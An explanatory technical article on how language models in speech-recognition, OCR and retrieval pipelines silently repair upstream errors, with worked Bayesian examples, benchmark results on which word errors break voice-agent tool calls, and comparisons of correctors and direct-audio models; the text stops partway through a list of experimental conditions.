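# Silent Repair of Upstream Errors by Language Models in Multi-Stage AI Pipelines

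## What a silent repair is and why language models make them

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which each program, or stage, works from the output of the one before. A speech recogniser, document reader or software tool produces text, and a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next) turns it into a summary, a filled-in form or an answer. When the incoming text is faulty or doubtful, the language model often makes a silent repair, which means it replaces the odd part with something more likely and doesn't mark the change. The repair may be right or wrong. A reader of the final output cannot tell which, or even that a change took place, because the model's words look the same as those from the earlier stage.

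For example, a doctor might dictate "give fifteen milligrams at night" for a drug that patients nearly always take in doses of fifty. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into text, and a language model then has the sole task of correcting the ASR output. A third program files the text in the patient record, where a nurse reads "give fifty milligrams at night". People confuse these two words too. In its *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, advises prescribers to add "five zero" after "fifty" so that nobody mistakes it for "fifteen".

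The recogniser considers several candidate transcripts, and some recognisers keep the best few in a ranked list (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Automatic Speech Recognition*). The hospital pipeline passes on only the top transcript, called the one-best output, without the alternatives or their scores. It could also pass on a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely a word or field is to be correct. Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*, obtained such scores from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, by averaging the values it gives to the fragments of each word. A score's reliability depends on its calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. For example, nine in ten of the words scored 0.9 should be correct.

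Two error rates recur throughout the research. Word error rate (WER) is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate a transcript from the correct text, divided by the number of words in the correct text. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters. In the drug order, writing "fifty" for "fifteen" gets one word in five wrong, which is a WER of 20%. It also makes three character edits in 32 characters (counting spaces), which is a CER of about 9%. Writing "a night" for "at night" would also give a WER of 20% because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, WER gives every word equal weight. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) point out in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* that a small transcription error may or may not change an automated action.

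### Fit to the signal, times prior plausibility

On the information available to the program, "fifty" is the better bet. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(text | signal) ∝ P(signal | text) × P(text)

P(signal | text) measures fit, or how probable the audio or image would be if the text were correct. P(text) is the prior, or how plausible the text is before considering the signal. The program picks the text for which the product of the two is largest. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, trace the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and to 1967 work at IBM on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into text. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* notes that the same equation applies when an image replaces the audio. In speech recognition, the prior is called the "language model", as *Cluster Expansions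 and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* defines it. A language model therefore brings a prior to a pipeline, whatever its task there.

Suppose the doctor mumbled, and the audio fits "fifteen" at 0.6 and "fifty" at 0.4. Suppose also that of all orders for this drug that are for one or the other, one in ten is for fifteen. Then:

- fifteen: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- fifty: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
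- probability of fifty: 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.857

The sound favoured the true word and the prior overruled it. The record shows "fifty", and the remaining 14% of doubt has disappeared.

The weaker the signal, the more the prior determines the result. If the audio fits both words equally well, the probability of "fifty" stays at its prior of 0.9. For "fifteen" to become the more likely word, the audio has to favour it by more than nine to one. A clear recording can do that, but one made in a ward with an alarm going off may not.

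The program's choice is sensible if the aim is to make few mistakes. If the prior is right for this hospital, about 86 of every hundred orders whose audio came out exactly like this one were for fifty, and no other policy makes fewer errors than writing "fifty" every time. But this policy puts the wrong dose in the record of every patient with the unusual dose, about 14 in each hundred. Unusual but true values are most at risk, and somebody often had a particular reason to dictate them.

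The prior may also be wrong, because a language model learns it from training text that may not resemble the ward's orders. If half the orders are for fifteen, the same audio makes "fifteen" the more likely reading, with a probability of 0.6, and a program that still applies the nine-to-one prior will be wrong more often than right.

Repair can wrongly change rare words, just as it can rare doses. Jurafsky and Martin work through the typed phrase "two of thew". "Thew" is an English word meaning muscular strength, but even assuming that people type 95% of words correctly, "the" comes out about 35 times as likely, and it is surely what the writer meant. But when the basic method is applied to every word of a text, it tends to replace correct but rare words, including names, with more common ones. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example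 from speech recognition. A speaker with an Indian accent read out "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper transcribed it as a much more ordinary sentence, "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

A run of words like that one may be partly due to another effect, which *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) describes for scanned documents. The prior for each word depends on the words before it, and the program has only its own guesses for those, so one wrong guess changes which words seem plausible next.

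Current language models learn from examples which output is probable, and they go from input to output in one step rather than looking up two tables and multiplying. Bayes' rule still describes good prediction, and it correctly predicts when a model will rely more on the signal and when it will rely more on what was common in training. The numbers inside a given model may not match the ones above.

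### What an edit can do to the text

An edit can have four outcomes. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of three of them from English medical dictation, where the corrector had the text but no audio. The corrector fixed an error when it changed "forxa", which is not a drug, to "forxiga", the drug the speaker had named. It replaced one wrong word with another when the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol", which the corrector changed to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. It did damage, meaning that it made correct text wrong, when it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

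The fourth outcome is invention, text with no counterpart in the signal. Jurafsky and Martin quote Whisper's developers as saying that early versions tended to output plausible but almost always incorrect names for the speakers. Many of the training transcripts included speakers' names, so the model had learned to predict them, although they can rarely be inferred from half a minute of audio. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) classifies invented words as a special case of insertion error and cites earlier findings that they often appear when a model gives too much weight to its linguistic prior.

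Error rates are a poor guide to which of these has happened. Changing "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin" leaves the word error rate (WER) the same, because both words are wrong. Naderi and colleagues report a stranger case, from a recipe. The speaker said "pour mayonnaise over all chill and serve", the recogniser produced "parme a nays overall chill and serve", and the corrector changed that to "parmesan over all chill and serve". The correction replaced mayonnaise with parmesan, but it counts as a good one by the usual measure, because the WER fell from 57% to 29%. The character error rate (CER) rose slightly, from 25% to 27.5%.

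Any of the four is silent if the output carries no mark of the change. If the output is also plausible, the reader has no reason to check it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory lists real cases of misheard verbal orders. In one, a nurse relayed an order for "Viscerol" to the pharmacy, which established that the drug was Vistaril, presumably because the name looked wrong and someone asked. In another, a patient received erythromycin instead of azithromycin. Both are common antibiotics, so nothing about the name on the order looked wrong. A language model between the nurse and the pharmacy might well have changed "Viscerol" to the name of a real drug, perhaps the right one, and nobody would have asked about it.

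*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) similarly grades recognisers' substitutions by whether the wrong word makes sense in its place and whether it sounds like the right one, since both properties make a transcript harder to check. A careful reader will miss a wrong word that has both properties, and often so will someone who listens quickly to the recording.

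Later stages also cannot recover information that an earlier stage discarded. In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that when a signal of uncertainty is lost between two components, human oversight further along cannot restore it. In the hospital example, even a supervisor who reviews the record carefully sees only the word "fifty".

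### Where in the pipeline repair happens

A separate corrector is the easiest place to inspect, because comparing its input and output shows every edit, provided that someone keeps the input. But a corrector that receives one-best output sees only the word "fifteen". The probability of that word given the audio may have been 0.6 or 0.99, and the corrector has no basis for treating the two cases differently. It needs some general assumption about how often recognisers err, and a prompt that asks for corrections does not supply one. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) gives a small example, in which a corrector without access to scores changed "what" to the more grammatical "what's", although the recogniser had given "what" high confidence.

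When a speech recogniser makes the repair itself, there is no earlier text to compare its transcript with. Whisper and similar programs generate a transcript word by word, basing each word on the audio and the words already written, and according to Jurafsky and Martin they implicitly learn a language model during training. Newer recognisers attach a full language model to the part that processes sound. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these newer recognisers depend on the sound of a given word. They took six recognisers and recordings of audiobooks, meetings and talks, replaced the audio of a chosen word or phrase with silence, and measured how far the probability of the correct text fell. Depending on the recogniser, 33–49% of the single words it had transcribed correctly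 were at most twice as probable with the intact audio as with silence. When the recognisers then transcribed the silenced recordings, they still produced 69–96% of the words and phrases that depended this weakly on the audio.

So a transcript can correctly contain a word that is no longer on the recording. Sailor and colleagues do not conclude that context alone produced these words, and some trace of a word may survive in the sound of its neighbours. Still, the result suggests that a recogniser does more than write down sounds. WER does not reveal how often this happens, since the share of weakly dependent words was almost uncorrelated with it across the systems and recordings (rank correlation of 0.03).

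The third place is a downstream model that corrects for an error while doing some other job, such as answering a question or filling in a form. The model may not write out the repaired text anywhere. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on school mathematics problems with an invisible control character inserted after every character. In about a third of its responses, one model, Qwen3-30B, did not write out a cleaned version of the problem, and a third of those responses were still correct. In another 45% of its responses, it wrote out a cleaned version with errors or omissions and worked from that. These proportions will not carry over to ordinary recognition errors, which are less heavy and regular, but there too a model can work from a reading of its input that appears nowhere in its output. *Investigating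 Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found neurons and attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) that help models recover the intended word from everyday typos.

An auditor can find a corrector's edits in the pipeline's files, if anyone kept them. The auditor can find a recogniser's edits only by going back to the audio, and a downstream model's edits may show up only as a wrong answer.

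### Readable text and faithful text

Most of the time people want the repair. Someone who dictates a message wants the text to say what they meant, and would be annoyed if every recognition error were preserved and labelled. Leaving an error unrepaired can also lead to a wrong command. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" in a noisy recording, and the language model produced a command to deactivate the feet. Guessing that the user meant "Heat down" would have served them better.

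A strong prior also makes many repairs correct. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the misspelling "acress" in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress". With word frequencies alone, their method narrowly prefers "across" to "actress". Once it takes the neighbouring words into account, the language model rates "actress" well over 100 times as probable as "across", so the method chooses the right word. Strong priors can also help with noisy speech. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech, the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser built on a language model, rose only from 4.7% to 7.4%. They credit stronger language priors with part of that resilience, though they also find that the design of the audio component matters more than the size of the language model. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that the benefit of correction grows with the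 recogniser's error rate and vanishes when there is little left to fix. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that one text-only corrector introduced errors into between 13% and 32% of the already-correct drafts it received.

Whether a repair is welcome depends on what the text is for. A search index over thousands of hours of recordings should hold the most likely word at each point. An occasional wrong word makes a search miss a recording or return an extra one, and the person searching can play the clip. The right aim is therefore to make the fewest errors on average, which the Bayes choice does. An index can even store both "fifteen" and "fifty", so that either search finds the order.

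Medical and legal records are different because people act on single entries and treat them as evidence of what was said. High average accuracy doesn't help a patient whose dose is wrong. If there is a 14% chance that "fifty" is wrong, calling the doctor is worthwhile whenever the error would do more than seven times the harm of the interruption, as it would with most drugs. In a witness statement, even a change from "what" to "what's" can misquote the witness. These records need to keep the recogniser's original word, the uncertainty attached to it and a note of any change, even if that makes them less pleasant to read.

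Spelling correctors have long faced a version of this problem. Jurafsky and Martin describe systems that never alter numbers, systems that replace a word only if the alternative is more probable by a set margin, and systems that flag a suspect word and offer suggestions instead of changing it. In the drug order, "fifty" was six times as probable as "fifteen", so a corrector that required a factor of ten would have kept "fifteen". These safeguards depend on the corrector receiving the text that the signal supported. If the recogniser's own language model has already written "fifty", a rule against altering numbers would preserve the wrong dose.

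## Which upstream errors change the final result

Builders of a busy pipeline can't check every word that passes through it, so they need to know which errors change the final result. Word error rate (WER) does not show this. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a test suite for voice agents, notes that one wrong character in a confirmation code barely affects WER but makes the code useless.

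### One wrong word at a time

In October 2026 Wang and colleagues published SpeechEvalX, a method for measuring how much each kind of speech recognition error matters to a voice agent. A voice agent turns a spoken request into a tool call, a structured command to another program, such as set_temp(22) for a thermostat. They took 594 English requests from two public benchmarks, 540 that require one tool call and 54 that require none. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, read a transcript of each request and wrote the call. A call counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments (the values passed to it, like the 22) matched the reference.

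When the model read the true transcripts, it got 82.3% of the requests right. When it read the output of three speech recognisers, it did worse:

- Whisper large-v3, with a WER of 6.3%: 74.9% right
- SenseVoice-Small, with a WER of 7.2%: 73.2% right
- Paraformer-large, with a WER of 8.1%: 71.9% right

Recognisers that got roughly one word in fourteen wrong caused the agent to fail on seven to ten more requests in every hundred. The model failed on 18% of requests even in the run on true transcripts, and without that run, those failures would also be attributed to the recognisers.

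These totals do not show which words are responsible, since a real transcript can contain several errors at once. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced errors one at a time, using 210 requests that each contained a word they could change from each of seven kinds. In "Set the temperature to 22", changing "the" to "a" raises the WER as much as changing "22" to "32", but only the new number alters the resulting call. The correct call is set_temp(22) in both cases, because the user still wants 22 degrees.

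For each kind of word, the loss is:

loss = (H − R) / N

N is the number of requests. H is the number harmed, meaning the model got them right from the true transcript but wrong after the edit. R is the number rescued, meaning the reverse. Changing a number in the transcript harmed 51 requests and rescued 5, so the loss is (51 − 5) / 210 = 0.219, or 21.9 percentage points.

| Word changed | Harmed | Rescued | Loss (points) | 95% interval |
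|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 20.0 to 31.9 |
| Number, date or identifier | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 16.7 to 27.6 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 12.4 to 22.4 |
| Word that selects the tool | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 8.1 to 17.1 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.7 to 13.8 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Any other word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.8 |

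A damaged transcript can fix a wrong answer, because almost any change of wording can change the model's answer, occasionally to the right one. Subtracting these cases from the requests that newly fail gives the net change in accuracy. Requests that fail both before and after the edit count in neither column.

The intervals for negations and numbers overlap a good deal, so the experiment does not show which of the two is worse, but both are clearly worse than function words. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced the same order, with losses ranging from 23.3 points for negations to 1.0 for words of no special importance.

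The loss for numbers is lower than one might expect. Wang and colleagues classed a word as a number only if it supplied a value in the correct call, so changing it should nearly always spoil the call. Yet 159 of the 210 number edits did not turn a right call into a wrong one. The model would have failed on some of those requests anyway, but probably not on most of them, and the paper does not explain the rest. The scoring rules may have accepted more than one value, or the model may have silently repaired the number. Anyone who uses the method should read such cases one by one, because a model that happens to repair an error in a test may not repair it in use.

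Wang and colleagues also tested whether the kind of word edited helps predict which edits will break a call, beyond whether the word is marked as critical. They trained a simple statistical model and measured how often it gave a higher risk to an edit that broke a call than to one that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.73 using several measures of how far the edit changed the text and its meaning, plus a mark for critical words. Adding the kind of word raised the score to 0.78. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a builder should keep separate entries for numbers, names and negations.

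Both language models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a larger one would probably lose less. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) turned an existing set of 313 written requests into synthetic speech and gave the audio directly to more capable models. Three of these models scored between 1.8 and 4.8 points lower than when they read the same requests as text. Among the requests that a model got right in text and wrong in speech, the most common fault was a wrong argument value, which accounted for between 39.5% and 57.2% of the failures, compared with 47.7% in SpeechEvalX. A better model can ignore a wrong "a" or "the", but it cannot detect that 22 has become 32 when both are reasonable temperatures and the thermostat accepts either.

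The ranking in the table applies to voice agents, and other tasks have different rankings. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) repaired one kind of word at a time in noisy transcripts of long conversations and measured how much the final result improved for each reduction in WER. When the language model had to summarise a meeting or answer questions about an interview, repairing names usually helped most, and repairing verbs or adverbs usually helped less. Summaries did not become measurably worse until WER reached about 20%. But when the task was to label each utterance as a question, a statement and so on, repairing function words helped all four models more than repairing verbs did. The models did poorly on that task even with clean text, so the result is weak evidence about function words in particular,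 but it is still a reason not to copy a ranking from one pipeline to another.

SpeechEvalX works only offline because it needs the true transcript to identify which word to change and the correct call to score the result. A live voice agent has neither, so it can't use the method to detect that a particular "32" should have been "22". Builders can still use the method to learn that numbers need protection.

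### Errors in documents that a system searches

Many organisations run OCR once over a large collection of documents and store the text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds the stored passages that best match a user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. An OCR error can prevent the search from finding the right passage, or leave the passage findable but missing something the answer depends on.

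In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built OHRBench, the first benchmark of these effects. It contains 8,561 page images from textbooks, contracts, financial reports, newspapers and other documents, with 8,498 questions about them. To test the search alone, they measured how much of the relevant text appeared in the two best passages. To test the language model alone, they skipped the search and gave the model the OCR text of the right page. Then they ran the two together and scored the final answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the expected answers.

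The complete system scored 36.1 with perfect text and 31.1 with the best OCR tested, a drop of 14%. That OCR came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and can transcribe a page directly. The search stage's score fell from 70.0 to 59.2, and the answering stage's score when working from the right page fell from 43.9 to 37.5.

The usual measure of OCR quality did not predict these results well. GOT and Marker had nearly the same edit distance from the correct text (a measure similar to CER), with Marker slightly worse at 0.28 to GOT's 0.27. Yet the complete system scored 29.5 with Marker's text and 24.6 with GOT's.

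Zhang and colleagues added two kinds of damage to the documents in increasing amounts. The first was recognition errors, which change what the text means. At the severe level, these reduced performance by nearly half for most of the search programs and language models. The second was changes to formatting alone, such as adding bold marks or writing a table in another notation. These mostly didn't affect questions about plain text, but they reduced performance on questions about tables, formulas and charts, by up to 12.7% in one of the search programs.

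Even when every character in a table is correct, its format can cause problems. Tables in HTML, the notation of web pages, were harder for the search programs to match. Tables in Markdown, a simpler notation, were easier to find but led to worse answers because Markdown cannot represent merged cells.

A larger language model helped more with OCR formatting errors than with recognition errors, which damage the content. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the share of questions answered correctly by 9.4 points when the formatting was damaged and by 3.5 points when the content was.

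*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a harder benchmark of 570 documents from working businesses. It tests ten OCR models on 11 types of page that cause trouble in practice, such as very wide charts, long receipts, old books and tables that run over several pages. In one example, somebody had corrected a contract by striking out "ninety (90)" and "$5,000" and replacing them with "sixty (60)" days and "$2,000" per day. The OCR program read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, so the stored text contained "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model that answered questions about the contract attributed the confusion to drafting errors. A reader would have concluded that the lawyers had been careless, even though the original contract was clear.

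The contract belongs to a class of documents whose formatting carries meaning. OCR accuracy on that class averaged 82.9%, and about 53% of the final answers were right. Pages with watermarks had a slightly lower OCR accuracy, 80.5%, but 90.2% of the answers were right, presumably because the surrounding text made up for characters the watermark had spoiled. Judging by OCR scores alone, one would expect similar answer accuracy for the two classes.

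Sun and colleagues located the failures by comparing the accuracy of the final answer with recall, which measures whether the passages returned by the search contain the evidence for the answer. They measured both with perfect text and with text from PaddleOCR-VL, the best OCR model in their test.

| Type of page | Change in recall (points) | Change in answer accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very long or very wide | about −22 | −20 to −22 |
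| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Table across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | −10.6 | −41.2 |

On very long and very wide pages, retrieval and answer scores fell together. The evidence usually did not reach the language model, so a better language model would not have helped. Where formatting carried meaning, the search usually found the right passage, but the OCR text had lost the formatting that the question asked about. To fix this, the OCR stage needs to record underlining, colour and strikethrough. Pages with several columns had both problems.

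The figure of −41.2 calls for some caution. A language model used general categories to write the questions for most page types, but people wrote the formatting questions and asked specifically about underlined, bold or coloured text, so OCR that drops formatting was bound to do badly. The result shows how much is lost when a question depends on formatting, but not how often real questions depend on it.

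The pattern held in other set-ups. When Sun and colleagues changed how they split documents into passages, the average gap between OCR text and perfect text stayed about the same (16.2 points against 16.7), and the ranking of page types was also stable across different search programs. They also tried searching with OCR text but giving the language model images of the retrieved pages. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%, although it rose from 40.3% to 51.6% for documents with meaningful formatting. Sending page images may therefore be worth trying for contracts with handwritten or struck-out changes, even in a system that otherwise uses text.

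### Whether direct audio avoids the problem

Arguably, the transcript is the weak point and a pipeline could do without it. Several current language models take audio directly and produce an answer or a tool call without a separate recogniser, so a recogniser's mistakes cannot affect their output.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, published in February 2026, sets out when this should make a difference. The comparison is with a cascade, a pipeline in which a recogniser passes a transcript to a language model. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The hypothesis applies when

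I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

This expression is the information the audio gives about the answer once the transcript is known. If it is close to zero, someone who has read the transcript would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the recording. Billa hypothesizes that in that case, a direct-audio model and a cascade built on the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

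In the condition, T is the transcript the recogniser produced, including its errors. When the task is to identify the topic of a news story, a few wrong words rarely matter and the condition holds. In the hospital example, the condition fails because the recording still contains some evidence for "fifteen" even though the recogniser wrote "fifty". The hypothesis therefore does not predict whether a direct-audio model would do better on the errors that matter most. Such a model might use the evidence left in the recording, or it might make the same guess internally.

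A direct-audio model can behave differently from a cascade simply because the two contain different language models. To isolate the effect of the audio, Billa built a matching cascade for each of three direct-audio models by pairing Whisper with that model's own language model, or "backbone". For Ultravox, for example, this was Llama-3.1-8B. A fourth system, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is closed, so it had no matched cascade.

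Ultravox behaved very much like its cascade. Billa measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.93 for sorting news stories by topic, 0.78 for common-sense questions and 0.75 for judging whether a film review was positive. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared mistakes, both had recovered the words correctly, so the error came from the language model. Other shared mistakes came from mishearing the words. In a question about a "mountie" at a subway station, both systems turned the word into "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

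Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade (0.54 to 0.85), so equivalence is a matter of degree. Both models still relied on something like an internal transcript. When Billa removed the patterns in their internal activity that predict the words, accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing an equally large random part of Ultravox's activity lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 12 points on the three tasks above.

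The direct-audio models did worse under noise. With a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points. The direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on the film reviews and the common-sense questions. On film reviews, Gemini was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade in clean audio but 5.6 points behind in the noise.

These tests measured classification on synthetic speech, so they provide limited evidence about tool calls. Replacing the large version of Whisper with a much smaller one hardly changed the cascade's answers, which means the tasks seldom depended on exact words. For example, a system can sort news stories by topic without knowing whether a company lost fifteen million or fifty million.

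A comparison that did use tool calls had the opposite result, with direct audio doing better than the cascade in noise. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (June 2026) also compared direct-audio models with Whisper cascades of about the same size, but trained both on the same written smart-home commands paired with the correct function calls. In clean audio, the larger direct-audio model got 90.2% of the calls exactly right and its cascade got 89.7%. With babble as loud as the speech, the direct-audio model got 55.3% and the cascade 44.8%. So the effect of noise depends on the model and the training, and Billa's result does not hold for all direct-audio models.

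The advantage was much less consistent for exact values. On a public set of home-assistant requests, the smaller direct-audio model was slightly worse than its cascade at extracting names and other details under the heaviest noise. In one case with milder noise, the user asked for rap music. Whisper transcribed "rap" correctly and the cascade requested rap, but the direct-audio model requested rock. The direct-audio model also left no transcript where an auditor could find the original word.

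Neither design is consistently better with newer and stronger models. In a comparison by Laskar and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live scored slightly higher as a cascade (71.3 against 70.4), Qwen3-Omni scored slightly higher with direct audio (60.4 against 58.9), and GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored almost the same with both.

A cascade must fail when the right action depends on something the transcript cannot contain. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) uses recorded or synthesised calls in which the words stay the same but the sound changes what the agent should do. In one, noise covers the name of a drug, and the agent should ask the caller to repeat it instead of confirming the prescription. Of the 23 direct-audio systems that could also run on a transcript, only 11 changed their actions in response to the sound more than a transcript-only pipeline did.

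In another call, a medical monitor beeps behind somebody who is agreeing to have their electricity cut off. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked about it, but three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway, so failure to detect a sound was not always the reason for a mistake. In most of Mangla's calls, the right response depends on the speaker's emotion, which is less relevant to transcription errors than the covered drug name is. The calls still show that a model with access to the audio may not use it. A builder who chooses direct audio has to test the same fields as one who chooses a cascade, and has fewer places to look for the cause when a test fails.

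### Ranking the fields in a pipeline

The experiments above suggest a procedure that a small team can carry out before release.

1. Collect typical inputs, and write down the true text and the correct final result for each. Run the language model on the true text to find out how often it fails without any help from upstream errors.
2. List the fields that can change an action. The definitions of the tools supply most of them, since every argument is a candidate. Add negations and the words that select one tool over another. For documents, add the order of columns and any formatting that carries meaning.
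3. Change one field at a time to a wrong value that the recogniser might really produce, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", and leave everything else alone. Include a harmless word as a control.
4. Compare each outcome with the correct result from step 1, count the harmed and rescued cases, and calculate the loss.
5. Rank the fields by loss.

Step 4 has to compare the output with the correct result, because the model's output from the true text may itself be wrong. It also helps to compare fields on the same inputs, with edits of the same size. When Wang and colleagues dropped that matching, the average loss for the words that mattered rose from 17.3 to 20.6 points, so an unmatched comparison can make a field look more important than it is.

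The number of inputs limits how finely errors can be ranked. With 210 requests, the interval for numbers was 11 points wide. With 50, it would be about twice as wide, so the ranking could still separate errors in doses from errors in words like "the", but not from errors in drug names.

For a system that searches documents, the team should also run each question twice, once with the passages that the search returned and once with the right passage supplied by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did, to see which stage a given error affects. A model that takes audio directly has no text to edit, but the team can cover one field with noise, as Mangla did with the drug name, and see whether the model asks for it again or fills in something likely. The same edits work on the values that tools return, which can be wrong without any error message.

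Changing one field at a time has a blind spot, since it misses errors that compound across several spoken fields. It also says nothing about how often each error occurs. Wang and colleagues counted the real errors of their three recognisers, and a name was wrong in 128 transcripts, a number in 104 and a negation in only 42. Multiplying each count by the loss for that kind of word gives an estimate of the calls that each one costs:

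- numbers: 104 × 0.219 = 22.8
- names: 128 × 0.171 = 21.9
- other argument values: 159 × 0.095 = 15.1
- negations: 42 × 0.257 = 10.8

Negations did the most harm per error but drop to fourth place, tied with the words that select a tool. The actual failures came in a similar order: 37 after a wrong name, 35 after a wrong number, 29 after another wrong argument value and 20 after a wrong negation. These counts are higher than the estimates, partly because a transcript with several errors is counted under each one.

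This calculation treats every failed call as equally bad, so a team should weight each failure by the harm it would do. A home assistant that plays rock instead of rap wastes a few seconds. Dropping the "not" from "do not give with warfarin" could harm a patient, so dropped negations belong at the top of a hospital's list even if its recogniser makes that error only once a year.

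## What language models fix and break in speech transcripts

Once a team knows which words matter most, it may want a language model to correct them before the next stage. The model fixes some transcripts and breaks others. Whether it helps overall depends on how it edits and how many transcripts were already correct.

### What a corrector works from

A corrector can start from a recogniser's one-best output or from a ranked list of its candidates. It may be a general language model following a written prompt, or a model trained on pairs of faulty and correct transcripts. *Predicting Compact Phrasal Rewrites with Large Language Models for ASR Post Editing* (2025) describes a trained corrector that starts from the one-best output of a Google recogniser. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) lists correction and rescoring among five ways to refine a recogniser's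 output. In rescoring, a language model ranks the candidates and picks one. A corrector writes new text, so unlike rescoring it can produce a word that no candidate contains.

*HyPoradise* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first open benchmark for correctors that work from lists. It pairs more than 334,000 lists, usually of five candidates each, with the correct transcripts. The lower candidates are worth keeping. On a set of audiobook recordings, the second candidate had a lower WER than the first in 14% of cases, and it had the right word in 34% of the cases where the first had a wrong one.

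As a comparison, the benchmark also gives the n-best oracle, which is the WER that would result from always picking the best candidate in each list. A corrector can beat this score, unlike rescoring, because it isn't limited to the listed candidates. In one business news recording, the recogniser's top two candidates had "xinnepec" and "xinepec" for the name of a Chinese petrochemical company. The corrector wrote the right name, "Sinopec", by combining the sound of the misspelling with what it had learned about Chinese companies. Correctors also introduce errors this way, such as changing a correct "fifteen" to "fifty".

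Training made a large difference. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on air-travel queries cut the WER on new queries from 8.3% to 1.9%, well below the oracle's 5.2%. Prompting GPT-3.5 had a much smaller effect, ranging from an 8.7% relative reduction in WER to a 0.4% increase across eleven test sets. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt brought reductions of about 10% to 21%. Chen and colleagues also noted that clean audiobook recordings left little to correct, since their WER was already 1.8%.

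### What the error rate hides

All of these results are changes in WER, which combines the words a corrector fixed with the words it broke. Kudryavtsev and colleagues, whose study came out in October 2026, separate the two with an identity:

improvement in WER = (repaired − damaged + insertions removed) / words in the correct text

A repaired word was wrong before correction and right afterwards, and a damaged word is the reverse. "Insertions removed" is the number of extra words before correction minus the number after it, so it is negative if the corrector added more than it removed. The identity is exact because substitutions and deletions are the words of the correct text that the transcript got wrong or left out, so each repaired word lowers their total by one and each damaged word raises it by one.

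Suppose two correctors each process 1,000 words and remove five insertions. The first also repairs 30 words and damages 20, while the second repairs 12 and damages 2. Both lower the WER by 1.5 points, but the first introduces ten times as many new errors.

The identity has a gap, since an edit like the one from "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin" counts as neither repair nor damage.

The break-rate is the share of error-free transcripts that have at least one error after correction. The fix-rate is the share of faulty transcripts in which correction reduces the number of errors, so a transcript counted as fixed may still contain some.

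### Correction with and without the audio

Kudryavtsev and colleagues used these measures to find out what a corrector gains from access to the recording. Their main corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts audio and can therefore transcribe speech itself. They ran it under five conditions:

- its own first draft, without the audio
- its own first draft, with the audio
- the output of a separate recogniser, without the audio
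- the output of a separate recogniser, with the audio
- the audio alone, as a control

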